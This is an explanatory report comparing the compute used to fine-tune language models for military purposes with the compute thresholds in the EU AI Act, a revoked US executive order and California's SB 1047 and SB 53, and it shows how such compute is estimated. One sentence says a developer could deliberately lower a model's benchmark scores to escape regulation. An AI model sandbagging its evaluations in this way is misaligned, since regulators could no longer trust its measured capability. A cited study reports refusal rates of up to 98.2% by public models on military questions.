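# Compute budgets of military fine-tuning compared with regulatory compute thresholds

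## Training compute and why laws use it as a threshold

Military fine-tuning loosely means training an existing large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, further on military text. In projects whose published records allow an estimate, this further training used far less computation than any threshold in AI law. The thresholds are 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in both a 2023 US executive order and SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. The result can change if one also counts the training of the original model, which may by itself approach or exceed a threshold. The comparison is only numerical, since most of these laws do not bind armed forces.

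### Tokens, parameters and operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Ruiz and Sell (2024) put the average token at three-quarters of an English word in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, their paper on the US Army's TRACLM models. At that rate, a 300-word page is about 400 tokens. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed pattern. The TRACLM models have 3 or 7 billion parameters.

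During a training run, a computer compares the model's prediction of each next token in a body of text with the token that actually follows, and at regular intervals it adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing a training run's total compute, measured in FLOP, with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP/s. Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. This is an upper limit, because real runs fall short of the rated speed.

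The exponent in 10^20 gives the number of zeros after the 1, and each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the quantity by ten, or one order of magnitude. This notation makes large gaps look small. The exponents in 10^20 and 10^25 differ by only five, but the second number is a hundred thousand times the first. If 10^20 FLOP were one second, 10^23 would be about 17 minutes, 10^25 a little over a day, and 10^26 eleven and a half days.

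### Pretraining and what comes after it

Pretraining is the first training run and usually by far the largest. Developers train a new model, called a base model, on an enormous, general collection of text to give it broad knowledge and a command of language. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, pretraining a leading system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

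Small base models take much less compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates from parameter and token counts that Meta's Llama-3.2-1B took 5.4×10^22 FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took 1.7×10^24. The "1B" and "8B" in the names stand for billions of parameters. The larger figure is about a sixth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Continued pretraining applies the same process to raw text from a single field, to teach an existing model that field's vocabulary and facts. Ruiz and Sell collected over 4,300 unclassified Army publications for this, totaling a little more than 80 million tokens. *UberWeb* estimates that Qwen3-8B was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, about 450,000 times as many.

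Fine-tuning in the strict sense uses a smaller, selected dataset, often questions paired with answers, to make a model good at a particular job or at following instructions. A base model, which has only been pretrained, continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions, so Ruiz and Sell trained their second model in a second stage on about 52,000 question-and-answer pairs. They call both stages fine-tuning. This usage is common, and it makes it harder to tell from a short description how much text a project used.

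LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method designed mainly to save memory. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. Ruiz and Sell point to a variant, QLoRA, that also stores the weights at lower precision. With QLoRA, researchers can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 280 gigabytes at full precision, on consumer-grade chips.

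LoRA reduces arithmetic by less than its reduction in memory use suggests, because the training text must still pass through every frozen weight. Counting only the small trainable matrices therefore underestimates the compute of a LoRA run. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions from public model descriptions, adds a correction for the computation through the frozen weights.

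Reinforcement learning rewards a model's good answers and penalises its bad ones, to bring its output closer to human preferences or to correct results in areas such as mathematics and code. Developers call reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together "post-training", and its share of total training compute has grown. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. They add that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

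### Why a military starts from an existing model

Cost is the clearest reason. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The final training run of TRACLM-v3, the Army's third version, took 26 hours on four A100s. That is 104 chip-hours, less than the 168 in a chip-week, so the run must have used less than 1.9×10^20 FLOP.

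The Army team's idea came from its analysts' work supporting Project Convergence, a large experiment that tests how new military technologies work together. In October 2022 they were using T0, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters, to summarise and sort documents on classified systems. They could not use a commercial service there, and few existed before ChatGPT. T0 worked well on ordinary prose but did poorly on text full of Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. Ruiz and Sell argue that a model trained on Army text and hosted by the Army addresses both problems and also lowers the risk that classified material leaks into a commercial environment.

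Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, make this possible. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds an argument about procurement. A defence model needs retuning as conditions change, sometimes with government data, and if only the original vendor holds the weights, only that vendor can do the work. The brief compares this with aircraft maintenance, where the US Army once rejected a helicopter bid, even though it was $3.6 billion cheaper, because it fell short of the Army's requirements for an open, modular design. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and had no figures on what open models would save.

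Commercial models also refuse many military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces, and found outright refusal rates as high as 98.2%. That maximum is a poor guide to how often a typical model refuses, but a staff officer asking about explosives or terrorist tactics would find a model that answers useful.

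### Why regulators count operations

Lawmakers who worry about large-scale harm from AI want to identify the few models that might cause it, preferably before release. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so laws use training compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler say compute should serve as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and tests of their capabilities would then determine which safeguards they need.

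Laws use training compute as a threshold partly because a developer can calculate it before training begins, once it has fixed the model's size and the amount of training data. Developers have good reason to do this when a run costs millions of dollars. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company would typically know it was going to cross a threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining started. A benchmark score exists only after training, and a developer could deliberately lower it to stay out of a law's scope. A developer could also reduce compute to stay below a threshold, but with the same training methods this would generally make the model less capable.

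Compute is also a single number that others can check. A regulator can compare an estimate based on the model's size and data with one based on the number of chips and the hours they ran, and ask for an explanation if the two don't match. A cloud company can in principle confirm the chips and hours without seeing the customer's data or design, although Erben and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the EU Act provides the legal authority to require this.

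Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run costs about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million at 10^25. They use a 2024 rental price that they call optimistic, and they exclude staff and earlier experiments. Thresholds at these levels do not affect universities and small firms.

The main reason is that training compute is linked to general capability. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, a pattern described by scaling laws. Smaller errors tend to go with better performance on useful tasks, and better performance makes misuse or failure more serious. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each of these links is loose and that compute is therefore "a very crude proxy for risk". Erben and colleagues note that pretraining compute correlates strongly with how well a model predicts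 the next token, but only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks, and that it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. This matters for military models because a model for sorting intelligence reports, for example, is built for one task or a handful.

Better training methods have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Developers can reach the same capability with less compute each year, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Although this could be a reason to lower the threshold, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many older models for a regulator to examine properly.

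The other is post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the computation models use when they run, cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model among the ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a threshold. It also notes that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on the compute a model uses when it runs. A small compute figure for a military fine-tune is therefore good evidence about effort and cost, but much weaker evidence about what the finished model can do.

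### Added compute and cumulative compute

Anyone who trains an existing model further can report the added compute, which covers only the new training, or the cumulative compute, which also includes the base model's training.

Suppose a defence ministry downloads a base model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, then uses another 10^20 FLOP to train it on field manuals. The added compute is a hundred-thousandth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. It is also only a thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The cumulative compute is 3.00001×10^25 FLOP, about three times the EU threshold. If the ministry had done the same training on a base model that took 10^24 FLOP, the cumulative compute would be below the threshold. The cumulative figure therefore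 depends almost entirely on which base model the ministry chose.

Experts disagree about which total a law should use. Recital 111, part of the EU Act's explanatory preamble, refers to a cumulative amount that includes fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone. They argue that the scaling laws rest on pretraining compute, so nobody has shown that a combined total predicts capability. They also argue that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1%. The largest share they know of is about 14%, apart from a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice the compute of its pretraining. Their other objection is that many downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same base model, and measuring each version would create too much paperwork for them and the regulator.

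Erben and colleagues, including Heim, later recommended a broader approach that by default counts all computation directly contributing to parameter updates in the deployed model, while allowing specific exclusions. DeepSeek's 20% partly explains the change, since a share that large can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

The older argument that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter still seems right for military fine-tunes. A run under 1.9×10^20 FLOP, such as the Army's, uses about a hundredth of one per cent of the compute behind a base model like Qwen3-8B, far below even the usual 1%, so counting it barely changes the total. It matters more whether the base model's own training counts against the military or contractor that modified it, which depends on whether the law treats the result as a new model. Erben and colleagues list that question among the open problems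 of the EU rules.

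## What each law counts when an existing model is modified

Suppose a defence contractor downloads a model that took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, then adds 10^20 FLOP of training on military manuals. The total compute is above both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, but the added compute is far below either. On the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, the contractor almost certainly does not become responsible for a new model. California's SB 53 is less clear, but its wording favours the contractor. The 2023 US executive order did not address the question and has had no force since January 2025.

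### The EU's two numbers

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The model's provider, roughly the company or body that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

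A provider can contest the presumption, for example by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and safeguards added to the model do not count in its favor. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

The lower figure of 10^23 FLOP comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), not from the Act. Training compute above this figure is a sign that a model is general-purpose if the model can also generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose the figure by estimating the training compute of eight widely used models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

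A model's abilities can override the 10^23 FLOP threshold in either direction in determining whether it is general-purpose. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because its task is too narrow. The maker of a military model could make the same argument, but it would be weak for a chatbot that started as a general model and can still write, translate and summarise.

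Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, reports that the spring 2025 consultation draft treated 10^22 FLOP as a sign of a general-purpose model. Anyone who modified such a model using a third of that compute, about 3×10^21 FLOP, would have become a provider, however large the original was. The Commission raised the 10^22 figure to 10^23 because its example models below that level came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover.

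The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to enforcing the Act based on this reading.

### The one-third rule

The Act places its duties on the provider, meaning the person, company or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it on the EU market under its own name. A ministry that commissions a model and places it on the market under the ministry's name is the provider, but the contractor is the provider if it sells the model as its own product. Supply has to be part of a commercial activity, and the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so the rule matters mainly for contractors that also sell to civilian customers.

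The European Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, so compute from further training adds to its total. Training by an outside party can create a new model with a new provider, but only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

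It can be unclear who counts as the outside party when a vendor lets customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it regards control over the weights as a possibly important factor. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a commercial model this way might therefore not count as the modifier.

The Commission made the test relative because compute depends on both the size of a model and the amount of text. Training a large model takes more FLOP than training a small one on the same manuals, so large models would reach a fixed limit first. With a relative limit, model size roughly cancels out. For ordinary further training of all the weights, reaching the one-third limit means training on a third as many tokens as the original developer used. Qwen3-8B was trained on an estimated 36 trillion tokens,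 so a third is 12 trillion, or 150,000 times the text the US Army collected for TRACLM.

The table applies the rule to known and unknown base models. The compute for Qwen3-8B is the *UberWeb* estimate, and the contractor's model is the hypothetical one above.

| Base model | FLOP used to train it | Added FLOP above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the edge of the general-purpose category | 10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
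| Qwen3-8B | 1.7×10^24 | 5.7×10^23 |
| The contractor's base model | 2×10^26 | 6.7×10^25 |
| A general-purpose model without systemic risk | unknown | 3.3×10^22 |
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | unknown | 3.3×10^24 |

The last two rows are fallbacks that apply only if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The limit is then a third of 10^23 for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Modifiers can often estimate the original compute from parameter and token counts, and this usually gives a higher limit because the fallbacks are based on the lowest figure for each category. For Qwen3-8B, the limit from the estimate is 17 times the fallback limit.

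The fallback thresholds apply only when the original model's compute is unknown, but some summaries present them as the main test. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* states the one-third rule correctly, then lists a third of 10^23 FLOP for all general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk, without mentioning this condition. For a base model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, a reader relying on that list would put the limit at 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The correct limit is 1.7×10^24 FLOP, about 50 times higher.

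The relative test also leaves a gap for models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. If a company adds 2×10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9×10^24, the cumulative compute is 1.1×10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the company has added less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test, and the original developer did not do the extra training. The same can happen with any base model trained with between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still find that the training significantly changed the model, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but based on compute alone, nobody would be responsible for the model exceeding the threshold.

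A modifier who becomes a provider has limited duties if the original model posed no systemic risk. It must document its modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative there. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier has the full set of duties, including notification. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold currently and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

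### What counts as compute in the EU

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or when checking whether a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, it counts cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

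The difference matters most for synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. A military project might, for example, have a large model turn field manuals into questions and answers. The cumulative total must include the compute spent generating such data, even data the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If the large model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The narrower definition for ordinary models excludes this compute because generating the text updates no parameters in the model being trained.

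The cumulative total also includes the compute behind any existing weights, including a base model's pretraining, when a developer merges two models or starts training from weights that somebody else trained. An outside modifier, though, would have to report this total only after passing the one-third test, which uses added compute to determine whether the modifier is a new provider.

The Commission leaves out several kinds of computation:

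- evaluating a model or testing it for dangerous behaviour;
- exploratory research, and experiments whose results the developer throws away;
- training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

Leaving out the parent's training is probably the most generous of these, since a distilled model can come close to its parent's abilities with much less compute of its own. Compute used to generate non-public text with the parent may still count toward the cumulative total, but it is usually far less than the parent's training compute.

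Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so using less exact arithmetic does not lower a developer's total. Providers may choose their own method of estimation as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. An error that size could affect whether a model close to 10^25 operations crosses the threshold, but it could not make up a gap of several orders of magnitude.

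These rules have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In May 2026, the Commission's public summary of the guidelines still gave 10^23 as the sign of a general-purpose model.

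### The revoked US executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set three compute thresholds (Federal Register, 2023). The best known was 10^26 operations for training a model. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The EU uses the same number as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the order's threshold had a different purpose and has no bearing on military text.

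The other figure, 10^20 operations per second, was a speed, and it applied to computing clusters.

The order used these figures to determine who had to report to the government. Under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, the Secretary of Commerce was to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The reports would cover training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how the weights were protected and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order did not ban any model or require a licence, and its figures applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

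The order's model threshold covered "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. The section contains no rule for fine-tuning and does not specify whether an earlier developer's compute carries over. On a literal reading, the contractor's derivative qualifies because more than 10^26 operations went into its weights. But the reporting duty fell on companies developing such models, and it is doubtful that 10^20 FLOP of extra training amounts to developing one. The Commerce Department could have settled this when it wrote its conditions for reporting.

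The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign person rented their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department chose another definition, such a model was one that required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign military fine-tuning a smaller open model on rented American chips would have met neither condition.

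President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack, a legal database. In a further order published that month in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under it. The order's 10^26 threshold is therefore only a historical comparison, as is the export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. That rule would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models at about the same level of compute, but the department announced in May that it would rescind it.

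### A separate fine-tuning figure: SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which dealt with fine-tuning explicitly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the clause quoted in JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

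*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, uses the term "covered model derivative" for a copy fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold. The bill's definition of critical harm included harm that derivatives caused, so small modifications did not take a model out of the bill's scope, though they did not make the modifier the developer of a new covered model.

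For a base model trained with 10^26 operations, California's fixed threshold of 3×10^25 would have been 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one third. For a base model of 10^27, it would have been only 3%, while the Commission's test would require more than 3.3×10^26 operations. A fixed threshold is easier for a modifier to apply because it does not depend on how much compute someone else used. But as base models grew, it would have covered proportionally smaller changes, as would the threshold in the EU's consultation draft. California's and the Commission's thresholds are both far above the contractor's 10^20 operations.

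### SB 53 and the outside fine-tuner

SB 53, signed by Newsom on 29 September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model (enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

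Under that definition, the contractor's derivative is very likely a frontier model. The original run alone used 2×10^26 operations, and the statute adds later training to that total. The contractor could argue that its version is no longer designed for general output, but this would be hard to defend for a chatbot that can still handle almost any subject.

The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", which is defined more narrowly. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the 10^26 specification requires. The contractor has used 10^20 operations. If the definition counts only the contractor's own computation, that is a millionth of the amount needed to be a frontier developer, even though the contractor has produced a frontier model.

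The counterargument is that the specification itself adds the original run to later modifications, so someone who fine-tunes a model already trained with 2×10^26 operations could be said to meet it without having done most of the training. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Curl (2025) concludes that the statute seems to count the base model's pretraining. He gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively and might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a sufficiently large one for customer service.

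One weakness in Curl's reading is that he quotes the statute as counting "pre-training, fine-tuning" and other stages, although those words do not appear in the enacted definition, and he does not discuss the requirement about what the person has used. That requirement would have almost no effect if anyone who modified a large model had to count all the compute previously used to train it. The law may also add the stages together simply to stop a company that pretrains a model and later improves it with reinforcement learning from splitting its own compute into two totals that each fall below 10^26.

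The legislature's findings also support the narrow reading, under which the contractor is not a frontier developer. In them, the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it leaves the risks from those companies' models to possible later legislation. The narrow reading is probably right, but the text leaves room for dispute.

Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute of each. This is sensible for a cautious client, since making a list takes little effort. But it does not settle what a court would decide, and the guide's definition of a frontier developer omits the statute's phrase about the compute the person has used.

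Under the broad reading, the contractor would have to publish a transparency report before or when it supplied its model to a third party, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It would also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, it would be a "large frontier developer" and would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments.

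The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a large arms manufacturer would pass the $500 million threshold on aircraft or missile sales. Lawmakers raised the threshold from $100 million in an earlier version, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. A small contractor covered under the broad reading would have duties but face no penalty under that clause. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and many defence suppliers would have one.

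Curl also sees a problem with the narrow reading, because a company could fine-tune an open-weight frontier model, sell something almost as capable, and face little oversight since another company paid for the pretraining. He proposes counting cumulative compute but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI business. That would exclude Airbnb, but probably not a firm whose main product is a language model for the armed forces. He also suggests that California may need to count the larger model's compute in distillation, which the European Commission does not count. New York will face the same questions under its RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

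Any change to California's 10^26 figure needs new legislation. Under the enacted text, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, although Curl describes it as able to update the definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must report to the legislature on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

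In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. The broad reading does poorly on both criteria when the base model's developer keeps its compute secret. Curl points out that Alibaba has not disclosed the figure for Qwen, so neither a company that fine-tunes it nor a regulator could be sure whether the total exceeds 10^26.

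## Calculating the compute of a fine-tuning run, and the hardware each threshold implies

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute even when its developer keeps the figure secret, as Alibaba does with Qwen. One method calculates the number of arithmetic operations from the model's size and the amount of training text. The other multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described both methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The European Commission accepts either method.

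Both methods work for fine-tuning as well as for large pretraining runs. Training a 7-billion-parameter model once on 100 million tokens of new text takes about 4×10^18 FLOP, or roughly three hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. The lowest limit at which the EU rules would treat a modifier as a provider is 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about 8,000 times as much.

### Counting operations from the model

A language model consists mostly of large grids of weights. To process a token, the computer multiplies the numbers that represent the token by the weights in each grid and adds up the results. Each weight therefore requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. This calculation, called the forward pass, produces a prediction of the next token.

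The backward pass works out how to correct the weights, starting from the error in the prediction and moving back through the layers. At each grid it does two calculations, each costing about as much as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the numbers that came into the grid, so that earlier layers can be corrected too. The other finds how the error depends on each weight in the grid itself. That makes 4 FLOP per weight, and 6 with the forward pass:

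training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

In the example, one pass over the training text takes 6 × 7×10^9 × 10^8 = 4.2×10^18 FLOP, and three passes would take 1.3×10^19 FLOP. A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, or 250,000 pages, slightly more than the Army's text collection for TRACLM.

The number of passes over the training data is easy to overlook. One of the models behind the 10^23 figure in the European Commission's guidelines has 2.6 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5×10^23 FLOP. Counting the dataset once would give just under 10^21 FLOP.

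The rule leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same stretch of text. That compute grows with the length of the stretch. Erben and colleagues checked the effect on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which was trained mostly on stretches of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on stretches of 131,000. The simple rule gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25, a difference of about 6%. They advise using the detailed formula if training moves mainly to stretches above 100,000 tokens, which is far longer than a question-and-answer pair or a chapter of a field manual.

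### Counting from chips and hours

The hardware method needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating. The European Commission's worked example uses 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is well below 100% because a chip often waits for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations can't start until others finish.

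Utilization is usually the weakest part of the estimate, since few developers report it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for language models. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range. Epoch AI's current methods guide, *Estimation*, gives 30% to 50% for large runs, and the Commission's examples assume 50%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the lowest range, 15% to 35%, for two Chinese developers. Those companies used the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed in the usual number format but slower memory and connections.

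At 40%, an H100 does about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. The example run would then take 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours.

If all that is known is that one H100 ran for three hours, the estimate is 4.3×10^18 FLOP at 40% utilization, 5.3×10^18 at 50% and 1.6×10^18 at 15%. The match between the 40% estimate and the earlier 4.2×10^18 is not evidence that the two methods agree, because the three hours came from the first method. Testing that would require a run whose developer published the number of tokens, the chips used and the training time.

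### Active parameters, and a test on DeepSeek-V3

The training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is such a run. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that parts of the network are split into many "experts" and each token passes through only a few of them. The rule should therefore count only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token.

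*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800 chips for 55 days. The compute, based on active parameters, is 6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion would give 6×10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the run above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

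The hardware calculation gives 3.9×10^24 FLOP, from 2,048 chips running for 55 days at 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s each. The two results differ by less than a fifth. The first result implies that each chip achieved about 3.4×10^14 FLOP/s, or 34% of the usual peak. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at about 1.5×10^15 FLOP/s. Utilization was only 22% of that peak, so a utilization figure is useful only alongside the peak speed it refers to.

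*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reports a similar check using its own cost formulas. It predicts 2.9×10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, compared with the 2.8 million chip-hours reported, which implies about 3.2×10^14 FLOP/s per chip. Together these results suggest that 4×10^14 FLOP/s is a reasonable figure for a well-run large project on H100s, and perhaps slightly high. A small team on a short run has less reason to tune its software, so it would probably achieve a lower rate.

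Erben and colleagues also report that, for 23 models in Epoch AI's database where both methods were possible, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The published record of Wuxin, a Chinese military model, allows the same comparison for a much smaller run.

### Why LoRA saves memory more than arithmetic

A LoRA run still passes the text forward through every frozen weight, then passes the error back through those weights to reach the added matrices in earlier layers. It skips only the last of the three calculations, which finds a correction for each original weight.

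*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines, calculates how much arithmetic LoRA saves on one N-by-N matrix of weights. Full fine-tuning needs N² multiply-and-add steps in the forward pass and 2N² in the backward pass, or 3N² in total. LoRA needs 2N² for the frozen weights plus 6NR for the added matrices, where R, the rank, sets the size of those matrices. With N at 4,096, LoRA does about 67% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning when R is 16 and 79% when R is 256.

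In the 7-billion-parameter example, LoRA would cut the run from 4.2×10^18 FLOP to about 2.8×10^18. Thinking Machines counts about 3 million trainable parameters in the matrices that a rank-1 LoRA adds to Llama-3.1-8B. Using only those parameters in the calculation would underestimate the compute by a factor of nearly 2,000.

LoRA's memory saving is much larger. Full fine-tuning stores a correction and several running averages for every weight, often at higher precision than the weight itself, so it usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA stores these extras only for its small matrices, so it needs only slightly more hardware than running the model.

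Not knowing whether a military model's developers used LoRA makes the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.5, which is small compared with the other unknowns. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind on very large ones.

Developers often also save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. This can add as much as one extra forward pass, so the chips perform up to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 in the formula. The European Commission lets developers exclude this recomputation from the total for the 10^25 threshold, but an estimate from chip-hours automatically includes it.

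### Synthetic data and sampled answers

Generating text takes only forward passes, about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, but the model that generates the training data is often much larger than the model being trained. Generating the example's 100 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would take 1.4×10^19 FLOP, more than three times the training compute. If the developers kept one sample in ten, they would have to generate ten times as many tokens, which would take 1.4×10^20 FLOP, about 33 times the training compute.

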